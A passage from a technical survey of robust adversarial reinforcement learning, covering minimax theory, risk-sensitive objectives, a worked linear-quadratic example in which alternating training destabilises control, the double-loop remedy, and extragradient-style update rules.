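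The coin toss and b = 0 form a saddle point with value 0.5625. The pair a = 1 and b = 0 has the same return, but the adversary can cut it to 0.25 by switching to b = −1. If training ended at this second pair, the measured return would equal the saddle point's value, even though the policy guarantees less than half as much as the coin toss.

Randomizing helps only with the right distribution. An agent that draws its action a uniformly from −1 to 1 secures 0.1875, less than if it always played a = 1, because many of its draws land near zero. Most policies in continuous control draw from a Gaussian. A Gaussian has one peak, so it cannot split its probability between two separate actions unless it is so wide that most draws hit the limits.

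The coin toss also works only if the adversary cannot see the result. An adversary that could see it would play b = −a, making u = 0.5a and the payoff 0.25, which is below the value of the game. Some model errors have the same effect. For example, a motor that delivers 0.5a instead of 0.75a is equivalent to an adversary playing b = −a, which is always within the adversary's budget. So when a policy is random, the guarantee covers disturbances that depend on the state or on independent chance, but not those that depend on the action the agent has just drawn. An error in the mass is often equivalent to a force that depends on that action.

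Some games don't require randomized policies. If the adversary instead replaced the agent's action a quarter of the time, the expected payoff would be 0.75a² + 0.25b². Each player's best choice would be the same whatever the other did. Tessler and colleagues prove that deterministic policies are enough in all games of this type.

### When randomised policies close the gap

In the finite discounted games that Shapley studied, max-min always equals min-max if the players may randomise. *Discounted Stochastic Games* sets out the argument. Take any guess V at the value of each state. In a given state, every pair of actions then has a definite payoff (the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state), so the players face an ordinary table of payoffs. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 gives every such table a value when both players randomise. Replacing the guess by these values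 yields a new guess:

$$V(s)\;\leftarrow\;\max_{p}\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p,\;b\sim q}\big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma V(s')\big]$$

Here p and q are probability distributions over the two players' actions. If two guesses differ by at most d, their updates differ by at most γd. Repeating the update therefore makes every guess converge to the same V, the value of the game. Each player can then play its best mixture for the current state and ignore earlier play. Iyengar's recursion for robust Markov decision processes has the same form but does not need mixtures, because the adversary sees the agent's action before replying.

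The same argument shows how small errors build up. If the agent's mixture in every state is within ε of the best for that state's table, its guarantee over the whole game can fall short by as much as ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

Robots have continuous actions. Tessler and colleagues prove equality for this case, still with finitely many states, provided that both action sets are closed and bounded and that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. The cap on the adversary's force, besides its practical purpose, keeps the adversary's action set bounded. Equality can fail without continuity. Sion and Wolfe constructed a game in which two players each pick a number between 0 and 1, the payoff jumps at certain points, and no value exists even with randomisation. Many walking tasks also contain a jump, because the episode ends as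 soon as the robot's height drops below a threshold, and a slightly harder push can decide whether it does.

### From policies to network parameters

Neural network training searches over weights, and minimax equality over policies does not imply equality over weights. Sion's minimax theorem, the standard one for continuous variables, applies when the payoff is concave in the maximising player's variables and convex in the minimising player's. (A function is concave if its value midway between two points is at least the average of its values at those points, and convex if it is at most that average.) In a one-step game, the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so both conditions hold.

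They fail over several steps, even without a network. Suppose the agent chooses "forward" in two successive states with probabilities p and q, and earns 1 only if it does so both times. Its expected return is pq. Never going forward earns 0 and always going forward earns 1, but the policy midway between them, p = q = ½, earns 0.25, which is less than 0.5, the average of the two returns. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) notes that Markov games are nonconvex and nonconcave even when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

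Shapley's result still holds because his proof handles each state separately. That argument fails for a network, because the same weights determine its action in every state. Averaging the weights of two networks is also not equivalent to choosing between their policies by coin toss. For example, a network with a single weight θ might play the one-step game with a = tanh(θ). It plays almost +1 at θ = 3 and almost −1 at θ = −3. Averaging these weights gives θ = 0, so the network plays a = 0, which guarantees nothing.

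In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) give an example in which the order of play determines the outcome. One player picks x to make sin(x + y) small, and the other picks y to make it large. Whoever moves second can set the sum to any number, so max-min is −1 and min-max is 1. They also show that when the payoff is continuous and both players' choice sets are closed and bounded, the problem with a fixed order of play always has a solution. The agent therefore still has a policy with the best worst case, but there may be no adversary policy to pair with it such that neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

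In the deterministic one-step game, alternating training cycles forever if each player always makes its best reply to the other's last move. If the agent plays 1, the adversary plays −1. The agent then switches to −1, the adversary switches to 1, and the agent returns to 1. The section on update rules covers two responses to this problem: treating the agent as a leader that anticipates the adversary's reply (Stackelberg play), and searching for mixed equilibria.

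Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022) note in *STay-ON-the-Ridge* that deciding whether a saddle point exists is NP-hard for general objectives, so they look for a local equilibrium instead. At a local equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by moving its parameters a distance of at most δ. Such points always exist if δ is at most √(2ε/Λ), where Λ limits how fast the gradient can change. But the condition is weak for such a small δ, because any point where both gradients are zero meets it. A move of length δ from that point changes the return by at most Λδ²/2, which is no more than ε. A local equilibrium therefore protects the agent only against adversaries whose weights are close to those of the one it trained with. A new attacker starts from random weights, which need not be close.

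Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate saddle point with high probability when both players are sufficiently wide two-layer neural networks with suitable random starting weights. Their proof requires the payoff to be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, although it is neither convex nor concave in the weights. A walking robot's return depends on its network's outputs through hundreds of steps of physics, and there is no general reason to expect it to meet this requirement.

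### Risk aversion as a game against an adversary

Pinto and colleagues' connection to conditional value at risk was informal, but for another measure of risk the connection to an adversary is exact. An exponential-utility objective gives a policy with random return R the score on the left of this identity:

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]\;=\;\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R]+\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

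P is the distribution of outcomes in the simulator, and the positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalises risk. Since e^(−βR) grows quickly as the return R falls, bad outcomes weigh heavily in the average. For small β, the score is roughly the mean return minus β/2 times its variance. As β grows, the score approaches the lowest return that has positive probability.

On the right, an adversary replaces P with a distribution Q of its choice. It pays a price for doing so, equal to the relative entropy (another name for Kullback-Leibler divergence) between Q and P, divided by β. A more risk-averse agent is thus an agent whose adversary can distort the world more cheaply. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) derives the identity for costs, where the signs are reversed. The proof takes one line. Let Q\* be the distribution proportional to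 P·e^(−βR). Expanding the definitions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R]+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

and the last term is zero at Q = Q\* and positive everywhere else.

The earlier example policy earns 100 in nine environments out of ten and 0 in the tenth. With β = 0.02, the adversary raises the probability of the bad environment from 10 to 45 per cent. This lowers the expected return from 90 to 54.9, and adding the adversary's penalty of 20.4 gives a score of 75.3. The policy that earns 80 everywhere still scores 80, because reweighting the environments does not change its return, so it ranks higher. With β = 0.01, the riskier policy scores 84.1 and ranks first instead.

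Conditional value at risk corresponds to an adversary that is limited, rather than penalized, in how it changes probabilities. It can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. When α is one tenth, the adversary can make the bad environment certain, which is why the riskier policy scored 0 on that measure. Chow and colleagues extended this equivalence to Markov decision processes, according to *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

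Over an episode, the relative entropy between two distributions of trajectories is the sum of the expected relative entropies at each step. The adversary can therefore distort the dynamics one transition at a time and pay as it goes. For a deterministic policy, a fixed starting state and undiscounted rewards, the identity becomes

$$-\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[e^{-\beta\sum_t r_t}\Big]=\min_{\hat P}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\frac1\beta\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

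Discounting complicates matters. Later rewards count for less, so the aversion to risk fades during the episode, and the best policy may need to know more than the current state. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, avoid this by applying the risk measure afresh at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[e^{-\beta V(s')}\big]\Big\}$$

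They prove that V is also the value of a robust problem in which the adversary may change the transition probabilities in any way but incurs a penalty for the distortion. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each next state by e^(−βV(s′)) and rescaling, which shifts probability towards low-value states. The standard robust Markov decision process is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the uncertainty set and infinite outside it.

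The adversary can only reweight events that P already allows, because the price of any other event is infinite. In a simulator without noise, each state and action has exactly one successor, so this adversary cannot change the dynamics at all, and exponential utility gives no protection against a wrong mass. Noise makes pushes affordable. If Gaussian noise of variance σ² acts on each force, an adversary that shifts its mean by w pays

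$$\frac1\beta\cdot\frac{w^{\top}w}{2\sigma^{2}}$$

This is Morimoto and Doya's penalty κ²w⊤w, with κ² = 1/(2βσ²). Control theorists had already proved similar equivalences for nonlinear and partially observed systems, as *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes. In *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2021) solve the game instead of optimising exponential utility directly, which is awkward because the logarithm and exponential prevent use of the usual policy-gradient formula. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they prove that their algorithm converges to the saddle point without a model of the dynamics. Its updates are nested, whereas the 2017 loop alternates between the players.

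## How alternating training can destabilise a system: a worked example

Training can succeed or fail depending on whether updates are nested or alternating, even with a single state variable. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) ran the 2017 loop on linear systems with quadratic costs, where a formula gives the result of every pair of policies. They found that the loop can turn a working controller into one that lets the system diverge.

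### The linear-quadratic game

At each step the state x changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t$$

where u is the agent's control, w is the adversary's push, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. Control engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a return, so the agent now wants a low number and the adversary a high one:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}R_u u_t-w_t^{\top}R_w w_t\big)$$

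Q penalises the state's distance from zero, R_u penalises the agent's effort, and R_w penalises the adversary's effort, as κ² does in H-infinity control. The sum is undiscounted and runs over infinitely many steps, and only the starting state is random.

Both players use linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so training only has to find the matrices K and L. Under standard assumptions this restriction costs nothing, because the game has a saddle point in linear policies. The agent's half of that saddle point also withstands nonlinear disturbances. With both policies in place, the system becomes

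$$x_{t+1}=(A-BK-CL)\,x_t$$

The pair is stable if the state decays to zero from any starting point, which happens when every eigenvalue of A − BK − CL is smaller than 1 in magnitude. For a single state variable, A − BK − CL is a number m that multiplies the state at each step, and the pair is stable when m lies between −1 and 1.

Zhang, Hu and Başar's example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. Left alone, the state would nearly triple at every step. If the square of the starting state averages 1, summing a geometric series gives the cost of any stable pair:

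$$J(K,L)=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2},\qquad m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L$$

The numerator is the net cost per unit of squared state, and a small denominator means the state decays slowly. The saddle point is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834, where m is 0.36 and the cost is about 34.

Zhang, Hu and Başar told their NeurIPS reviewers that they had picked the matrices at random, subject to the paper's assumptions. They also gave both players exact gradients, so sampling noise cannot explain what follows.

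### First failure: an adversary with no best response

A designer would naturally start with a controller that works without an adversary, such as K = −4.6, which gives m = 2.7 − 2.07 = 0.63. The loop then freezes the agent and trains the adversary, starting from L = 0. Zhang, Hu and Başar do not list the costs at each step, but we can calculate them by putting the paper's numbers into the formula for J.

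| L | m | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 102.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |

At L ≈ 2.467, m reaches 1. The adversary's penalty there is 12.6 per unit of squared state, less than the agent's 22.2, so the numerator stays positive while the denominator shrinks to zero. The cost therefore grows without limit, and the adversary has no best response. Every improvement in its payoff brings the system closer to instability. A smaller step size only delays this. Zhang, Hu and Başar used a step of 10⁻¹⁰, and L still moved directly toward the unstable region.

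The same conclusion follows from the Riccati equation for the adversary's problem. If a best response to K exists, the resulting worst-case cost P satisfies

$$P=Q+R_uK^2+(A-BK)^2\,\frac{R_wP}{R_w-C^2P}$$

For K = −4.6 this reduces to 0.0225P² − 1.749P + 45.95 = 0. The discriminant, 3.06 − 4.14, is negative, so the equation has no real root.

Once the pair is unstable, the infinite sum no longer defines a usable objective and training cannot continue. Monitoring the cost may give no warning of this. In the ordinary one-player problem, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of stability. In the game, it can stay finite at the edge and even beyond it, because the adversary's penalty terms can cancel the agent's costs (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*).

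### Second failure: an agent that exploits a frozen adversary

K = −6.6 avoids the first problem. Without an adversary, m is −0.27, so the state overshoots zero slightly and dies away. The smallest push that would destabilise this system is L = −4.87. Its penalty to the adversary is 49.1 per unit of squared state, more than the agent's penalty of 44.6, so the adversary would lose more than it gained. The Riccati equation now has a suitable root, P = 54.1, and the adversary's training settles on its best response, L = −2.5606.

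The loop then freezes the adversary and trains the agent. With L fixed, the net weight on the state is 1 − 2.0736 × 2.5606², or about −12.6, and the agent's cost becomes

$$J(K)\approx\frac{K^2-12.6}{1-(2.316+0.45K)^2}$$

The costs below are again calculated from the paper's numbers.

| K | m with the frozen adversary | m with no adversary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6.6 | −0.65 | −0.27 | 54 |
| −5 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 12 |
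| −4 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 4.6 |
| −3 | 0.97 | 1.35 | −54 |
| −2.95 | 0.99 | 1.37 | −169 |

The cost falls without bound as K approaches −2.92, where m reaches 1. The frozen adversary's action subtracts 13.6 from the cost per unit of squared state, whatever the agent does. Once K is closer to zero than about −3.55, the agent adds less than 13.6 per unit, so it lowers the total cost by making the state last longer. By then K has also passed −3.78, beyond which the agent alone cannot stabilise the system. At K = −3, the state would grow by 35 per cent per step without the adversary.

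Zhang, Hu and Başar observed this with 100 updates per phase. They report that even with an infinitesimal step size, training reaches the unstable region if the phase lasts long enough. The instability comes from training the agent too far against a fixed adversary.

Bu and colleagues had already warned that when the weight is negative, the agent's best policy may not be a stabilising one. But the agent can still have a best response with a negative weight. At the saddle point the weight is −0.62, but the agent's own effort keeps the numerator positive at both edges of stability, so its best response exists.

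### The robust stability condition

The two starting points differ in whether the adversary can afford to destabilise the system. In the scalar case, the smallest push that does so has |L| = (1 − |A − BK|)/|C|. Its charge, R_wL², exceeds the agent's cost, Q + R_uK², exactly when

$$\frac{|C|\,\sqrt{Q+R_uK^2}}{\sqrt{R_w}\,\big(1-|A-BK|\big)}<1$$

The left-hand side is the H-infinity norm of the controlled system, which is the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the disturbance's size. The output consists of the state and control, weighted by Q and R_u, and the disturbance is weighted by R_w. Size is the square root of the total squared value over time.

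For systems with several state variables, Zhang, Hu and Başar's robust stability condition requires K to stabilise the system without an adversary. The matrix version of the Riccati equation must also have a positive semidefinite solution P for which R_w − C⊤PC is positive definite. This is equivalent to an H-infinity norm below 1. When the condition holds, the adversary has exactly one stabilising best response, and the worst-case cost is finite. The condition is also close to necessary.

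| K | m with no adversary | H-infinity norm | Robustly stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | No |
| −5.4957 (saddle point) | 0.23 | 0.75 | Yes |
| −6 | 0 | 0.63 | Yes |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | Yes |

Every K between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the system without an adversary, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 meet the robust stability condition. A controller chosen for working well in the unchanged simulator may therefore fail to meet it.

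The small gain theorem implies that a lower norm also guarantees tolerance of larger model errors. K = −6 has a lower norm than the saddle point, so the saddle point is not the most robust choice by this measure. The saddle point minimises the worst-case cost for one particular penalty on disturbance, which only requires the norm to stay below 1.

### The double-loop algorithm

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to let the adversary respond fully after every single step by the agent.

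1. Freeze K and train the adversary until it reaches its best response L(K). Start each time from an L that keeps the system stable, for which L = 0 is enough.
2. Take one step on K, then return to the first stage.

The step is a natural policy gradient, which is the ordinary gradient rescaled by how much the system visits each part of the state space:

$$K_{n+1}=K_n-\eta\,\nabla_K J\big(K_n,L(K_n)\big)\,\Sigma_n^{-1}$$

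Σ_n is the expected sum of xx⊤ along the trajectory and η is the step size. In the scalar example the update works out as

$$K_{n+1}=K_n-2\eta\big[(R_u+B^2\tilde P)K_n-AB\tilde P\big],\qquad \tilde P=\frac{R_wP}{R_w-C^2P}$$

Starting from K = −6.6 with the largest η that the convergence theorem allows, about 0.018, the formula gives the following run.

| Agent's steps | K | Adversary's best response | Worst-case cost |
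|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.60 | −2.56 | 54.1 |
| 1 | −5.78 | 0.40 | 35.0 |
| 2 | −5.66 | 0.60 | 34.3 |
| 3 | −5.59 | 0.72 | 34.1 |
| Saddle point | −5.50 | 0.88 | 34.0 |

The first row shows the pair of policies from which the alternating loop failed, and the agent's first step has the same direction in both algorithms. But that step reverses the sign of the adversary's best response. The double loop updates the adversary to match before the agent steps again, so the agent cannot keep exploiting the old push.

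The theorem states that if K₀ meets the robust stability condition and η is at most 1/(2‖R_u + B⊤P̃B‖), with P̃ calculated at K₀, then K converges to the saddle point at a rate of O(1/N), where N is the number of steps the agent has taken. Halving the bound on the error therefore takes twice as many steps. Convergence is faster close to the saddle point. In the run above, the second and third steps each remove about 40 per cent of the remaining distance. The adversary's training converges at a linear rate, so its error falls by at least a fixed fraction per step.

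Every K along the way also meets the robust stability condition, and this depends on the step limit. In the ordinary one-player problem, the cost rises to infinity at the edge of the stable region, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the cost cannot cross that edge. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, stress that the robust problem has no such barrier. In the scalar example, the worst-case cost is about 65 at one edge of the robust range and 48 at the other, and just outside the range there is no finite worst case. A single step from −6.6 to −4.95 would lower the cost from 54 to about 46 but leave the controller with almost no margin.

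Other schedules sometimes work, although no proof guarantees it. Zhang, Hu and Başar found that one adversary step per agent step was enough in their simulations if the start was robustly stable. Updating both players at once with the same step size usually worked too. But some schedules with several adversary steps failed even from a robustly stable start. They could not say exactly which starts the simpler methods need.

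An earlier proof by Zhang, Yang and Başar, in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), has the adversary take the slow outer steps. As Bu and colleagues describe it, the proof assumes that the net weight on the state, Q − L⊤R_wL, is positive at the saddle point, and relies on projecting the adversary's policy back whenever the weight gets too low. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the scalar example, where the weight is −0.62. Bu and colleagues removed the assumption and the projection, and proved that either player can take the outer steps if training starts in a suitable place.

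### Repairing a bad start

The double loop still needs a robustly stable K₀. From K = −4.6 it fails at its first stage, because the adversary has no best response. Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore add a preliminary phase without an adversary, which lowers the H-infinity norm until it drops below 1. The program changes each entry of K slightly up and down, measures the norm both times, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. It then moves K in the direction that lowers the norm. This requires evaluating the norm, which engineers can estimate from data if they lack a model.

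In the scalar example, K started at −4.6 and the step size was 0.007. By the formula for the norm, K enters the robust range after roughly 55 steps. From there, even the simple schedule of one step for each player in turn converged quickly to the saddle point.

In 2020 this repair had no guarantee. The norm need not be a convex function of K, so descent could get stuck, and it has kinks where no gradient exists. The example has one at K = −6, where the norm is also lowest. In *Global Convergence of Direct Policy Search for State-Feedback H∞ Robust Control*, Guo and Hu (2022) proved that every Clarke stationary point, the counterpart of a point with zero gradient for functions with kinks, is a global minimum. They also gave a descent method that stays among the stabilising controllers and eventually reaches the minimum. So if any controller has a norm below 1, descent from any stabilising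 start can find one.

*Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings* (Wang and Tang, 2026) gives the first bound on the number of norm evaluations this takes. The proof adds an auxiliary matrix and changes variables, which turns the set of controllers and achievable norms into a convex set. To get within ε of the lowest norm with high probability, the algorithm needs a number of evaluations proportional to the number of entries in K and, up to a logarithmic factor, to 1/ε³, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. The repair rarely needs much precision, since it only has to push the norm below 1. The bound assumes exact evaluations, so it does not yet cover norms estimated from noisy data.

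### Learning without a model

One reviewer asked why adversarial training should be used, since a classical method can compute the robust controller directly when the matrices are known. Zhang, Hu and Başar replied that classical methods are hard to run without a model and scale less well to large systems. They had assumed a known model to isolate the stability problem, which they expected to worsen with sampling.

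Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then proved that a nested method can work using only sampled trajectories, for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. Sampling errors could push K out of the robust region, so their proof has to show that K stays at least a fixed distance from the region's edge throughout training. They gave the first bound on the number of samples needed to solve a zero-sum linear-quadratic game by policy gradients. Wu, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*, reduced this bound by several orders of magnitude, to about 1/ε² samples for an error of ε.

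The double loop also assumes that the adversary reaches its exact best response, which no program can do in finite time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Cui, Başar and Jiang, 2022) shows that K still ends up in a small neighbourhood of the optimum if the error at each step is small enough. It also proves that the adversary's phase does not have to keep getting longer as training goes on, a question that earlier proofs had left open.

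A different approach is to learn the model first. *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates the matrices from data while controlling the system. It selects a model that fits the data and provably has a stabilising saddle point, then uses that saddle point's policies. The proof assumes persistent excitation, meaning that the system moves in enough different ways for the algorithm to identify its dynamics from the data.

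Another reviewer regretted that the analysis covers only agents that observe the full state, which real sensors rarely provide. In *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, Soleymani and Jaillet (2026) extended H-infinity norm theory to controllers that receive only some measurements, and proved convergence rates for policy search on a suitably restricted set of them. This advances the repair stage but does not prove that the adversarial game converges.

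Training against an adversary that can push in any direction may also be too pessimistic when engineers know where their model is wrong, for instance only in the motors. In *Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Keivan, Havens and colleagues (2021) handle such structured errors by alternating between training the controller with the double loop and adjusting scaling factors that describe where errors can enter. Like the classical version, which uses a known model, this procedure may not reach the global optimum.

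### Real systems are rarely linear

The broadest objection in the published NeurIPS reviews (2020) was that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. Zhang, Hu and Başar answered that a designer could train a controller for each region where the system is nearly linear and then combine the controllers. Their guarantees would hold within each region but not for the whole. They also noted that the disturbance w can depend nonlinearly on the state, so it can represent the error of a linear approximation. This covers a mildly nonlinear system if the error stays within the limit set by the norm, but a walking robot whose foot strikes the ground is a much harder case.

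Neither failure carries over unchanged to the 2017 experiments. Pinto and colleagues' adversary is not penalised for its pushes, so the agent cannot gain by driving up the adversary's penalty. The adversary's force is also capped, and destabilising a linear system requires pushes that grow with the state. In the scalar example, an adversary with capped force could not make the state diverge even at K = −4.6, because the state would eventually stay within about 0.41 times the cap.

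Something close to the first failure does occur with neural networks when the adversary has no such limit. Lee and Lee report that an adversary without explicit regularisation can raise the cost without bound by pushing harder, which keeps the two policies from settling. For robots with a capped adversary, the linear example is better evidence about the training schedule than about divergence. An agent trained for a long phase against a frozen opponent is rewarded for exploiting that opponent's current habits, and what it learns may be useless or harmful once the opponent changes. The double loop avoids this by retraining the adversary after every agent step. For a neural network, however, each retraining is a full reinforcement-learning run, so practical algorithms need ways to anticipate the adversary's response with less computation.

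## Update rules for finding the saddle point

Several update rules need less computation than the double loop. They take one or a few steps per player and are designed to correct for how the two players' steps interact.

### Why plain gradient steps circle

Suppose the agent picks a number x, the adversary picks a number y, and the agent's return is xy. The saddle point is (0, 0), because a player that chooses 0 fixes the return at 0 whatever the other does. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the agent uphill and the adversary downhill, they move to

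$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x$$

Squaring and adding cancels the cross terms:

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

Each step moves (x, y) further from the saddle point. With η = 0.1, 100 steps multiply the distance by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. A smaller η slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it, because the step direction (y, −x) is always at right angles to the line from the saddle point to (x, y).

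The 2017 loop alternates updates, so the adversary responds to x′ instead of x. This keeps x² + ηxy + y² constant, so (x, y) cycles forever around a nearly circular ellipse.

Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, looks one step ahead. Both players take a trial step, measure the gradients at the trial point, then return to where they were and apply those gradients instead:

$$x'=x+\eta(y-\eta x)=(1-\eta^2)x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta(x+\eta y)=(1-\eta^2)y-\eta x$$

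The squared distance now changes by a factor of (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴ per step. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, and 100 steps reduce the distance to about 0.61 of its starting value. The look-ahead adds the terms −η²x and −η²y, which pull towards the saddle point enough to outweigh the outward drift.

Extragradient needs two gradients per step, while optimistic methods need only one because they reuse the previous gradient. They replace g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which estimates the next gradient from the last two. Extragradient and optimistic methods do equally well on this game.

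| Update rule (η = 0.1) | Gradients per player per step | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 |
| Alternating | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.61 |

Another option is to average the policies over training, because a pair that circles the saddle point has an average close to it. Older theory mostly concerns such averages. In *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) point out that averaging is infeasible for large machine-learning models. Averaging the weights of two networks also does not mix their policies, as the tanh example showed. Designers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the final policies are themselves close to the saddle point.

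### Extragradient with entropy regularisation

Cen and colleagues combine the look-ahead with a bonus for randomness. In a one-step game with payoff table A, let the agent's mixture over its actions be p and the adversary's be q. The regularised game is

$$\max_p\min_q\; p^{\top}Aq+\tau H(p)-\tau H(q)$$

H is the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus. For any positive τ this game has exactly one solution, the quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(payoff/τ). Suppose the agent in the earlier one-step game may play only 1 or −1, and the adversary only −1, 0 or 1. In the regularised solution, the agent plays 1 and −1 with equal probability at every temperature. The adversary plays its best action, 0, about 48 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1 and 99.6 per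 cent at τ = 0.01. Lowering τ brings the solution closer to the original saddle point.

The agent first computes a trial mixture p̄, and the adversary a trial mixture q̄ in the same way with the sign of the payoff reversed. Both then update from their original mixtures against the opponent's trial mixture. The agent's two steps are

$$\bar p(a)\propto p(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta(Aq)_a},\qquad p'(a)\propto p(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\,e^{\eta(A\bar q)_a}$$

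The exponential gives more weight to actions with higher payoffs, while the power 1 − ητ moves the old mixture slightly towards uniform. Cen and colleagues also analyse an optimistic version that computes payoffs once per iteration instead of twice, but its maximum step size is roughly half as large.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the regularised solution is provably multiplied by at most 1 − ητ in each iteration. To find a pair with a duality gap of ε in the original game, the designer sets τ in proportion to ε, and the number of iterations grows as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For example, with 100 actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and a target gap of 0.1, the formulas give τ ≈ 0.0027 and a step size η of about 0.5, so each tenfold reduction in the divergence takes about 1,700 iterations.

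For discounted Markov games, the algorithm nests this method inside dynamic programming. It solves a regularised one-step game in every state, updates the values and repeats. This takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε) iterations in total, again up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million. The number of iterations barely depends on the number of states, but each iteration has to update every state, which is infeasible for the half-cheetah, whose state space has 10¹⁷ states when finely divided. The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions and payoffs without sampling noise, and they do not cover neural networks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) applies the entropy bonus to continuous control with SAC and lowers the adversary's temperature during training, a method covered in the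 next section.

### Convergence of the final policies: results from 2025 and 2026

Recent proofs have weakened the assumption of exact payoffs and extended last-iterate guarantees to simpler algorithms. For one-step games, *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) gives a general method for turning an algorithm whose average converges into one whose last iterate converges. With exact gradients, the duality gap after T rounds is proportional to (log d)/T, where d is the larger number of actions. If each player observes only the payoff of the action it took, the bound is much weaker, about (d/T)^(1/5).

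Markov games are harder because the payoffs in one state depend on the estimated values of the states that follow. If those estimates change quickly, the policies must keep adjusting to new payoffs, but if they change slowly, they take a long time to become accurate. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) therefore uses two sets of estimates. The first is a moving average that quickly tracks the observed returns. The second, which the policies learn from, stays fixed until every state has supplied at least one new transition, and then changes by a capped amount. A penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero keeps both players exploring.

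The two players learn from a single run of the game, without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities and without seeing each other's actions. The duality gap after t steps falls as t^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. The best earlier rate for the policies in use at every step was slightly worse than t^(−1/9), which means halving the gap took more than 512 times as many steps. Zhang's proof assumes that the game reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do. A task in which a bad move can make some states unreachable violates this assumption.

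*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms closer to the 2017 loop. Both players use policy gradients, and either take turns or nest one player's updates inside the other's. A player's payoff may be any concave function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there, which includes ordinary rewards. Subtracting a small multiple of the squared frequencies from one player's payoff makes that player's best response unique and keeps it from changing abruptly when the opponent changes slightly. With this change, both schedules reach an approximate saddle point in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ).

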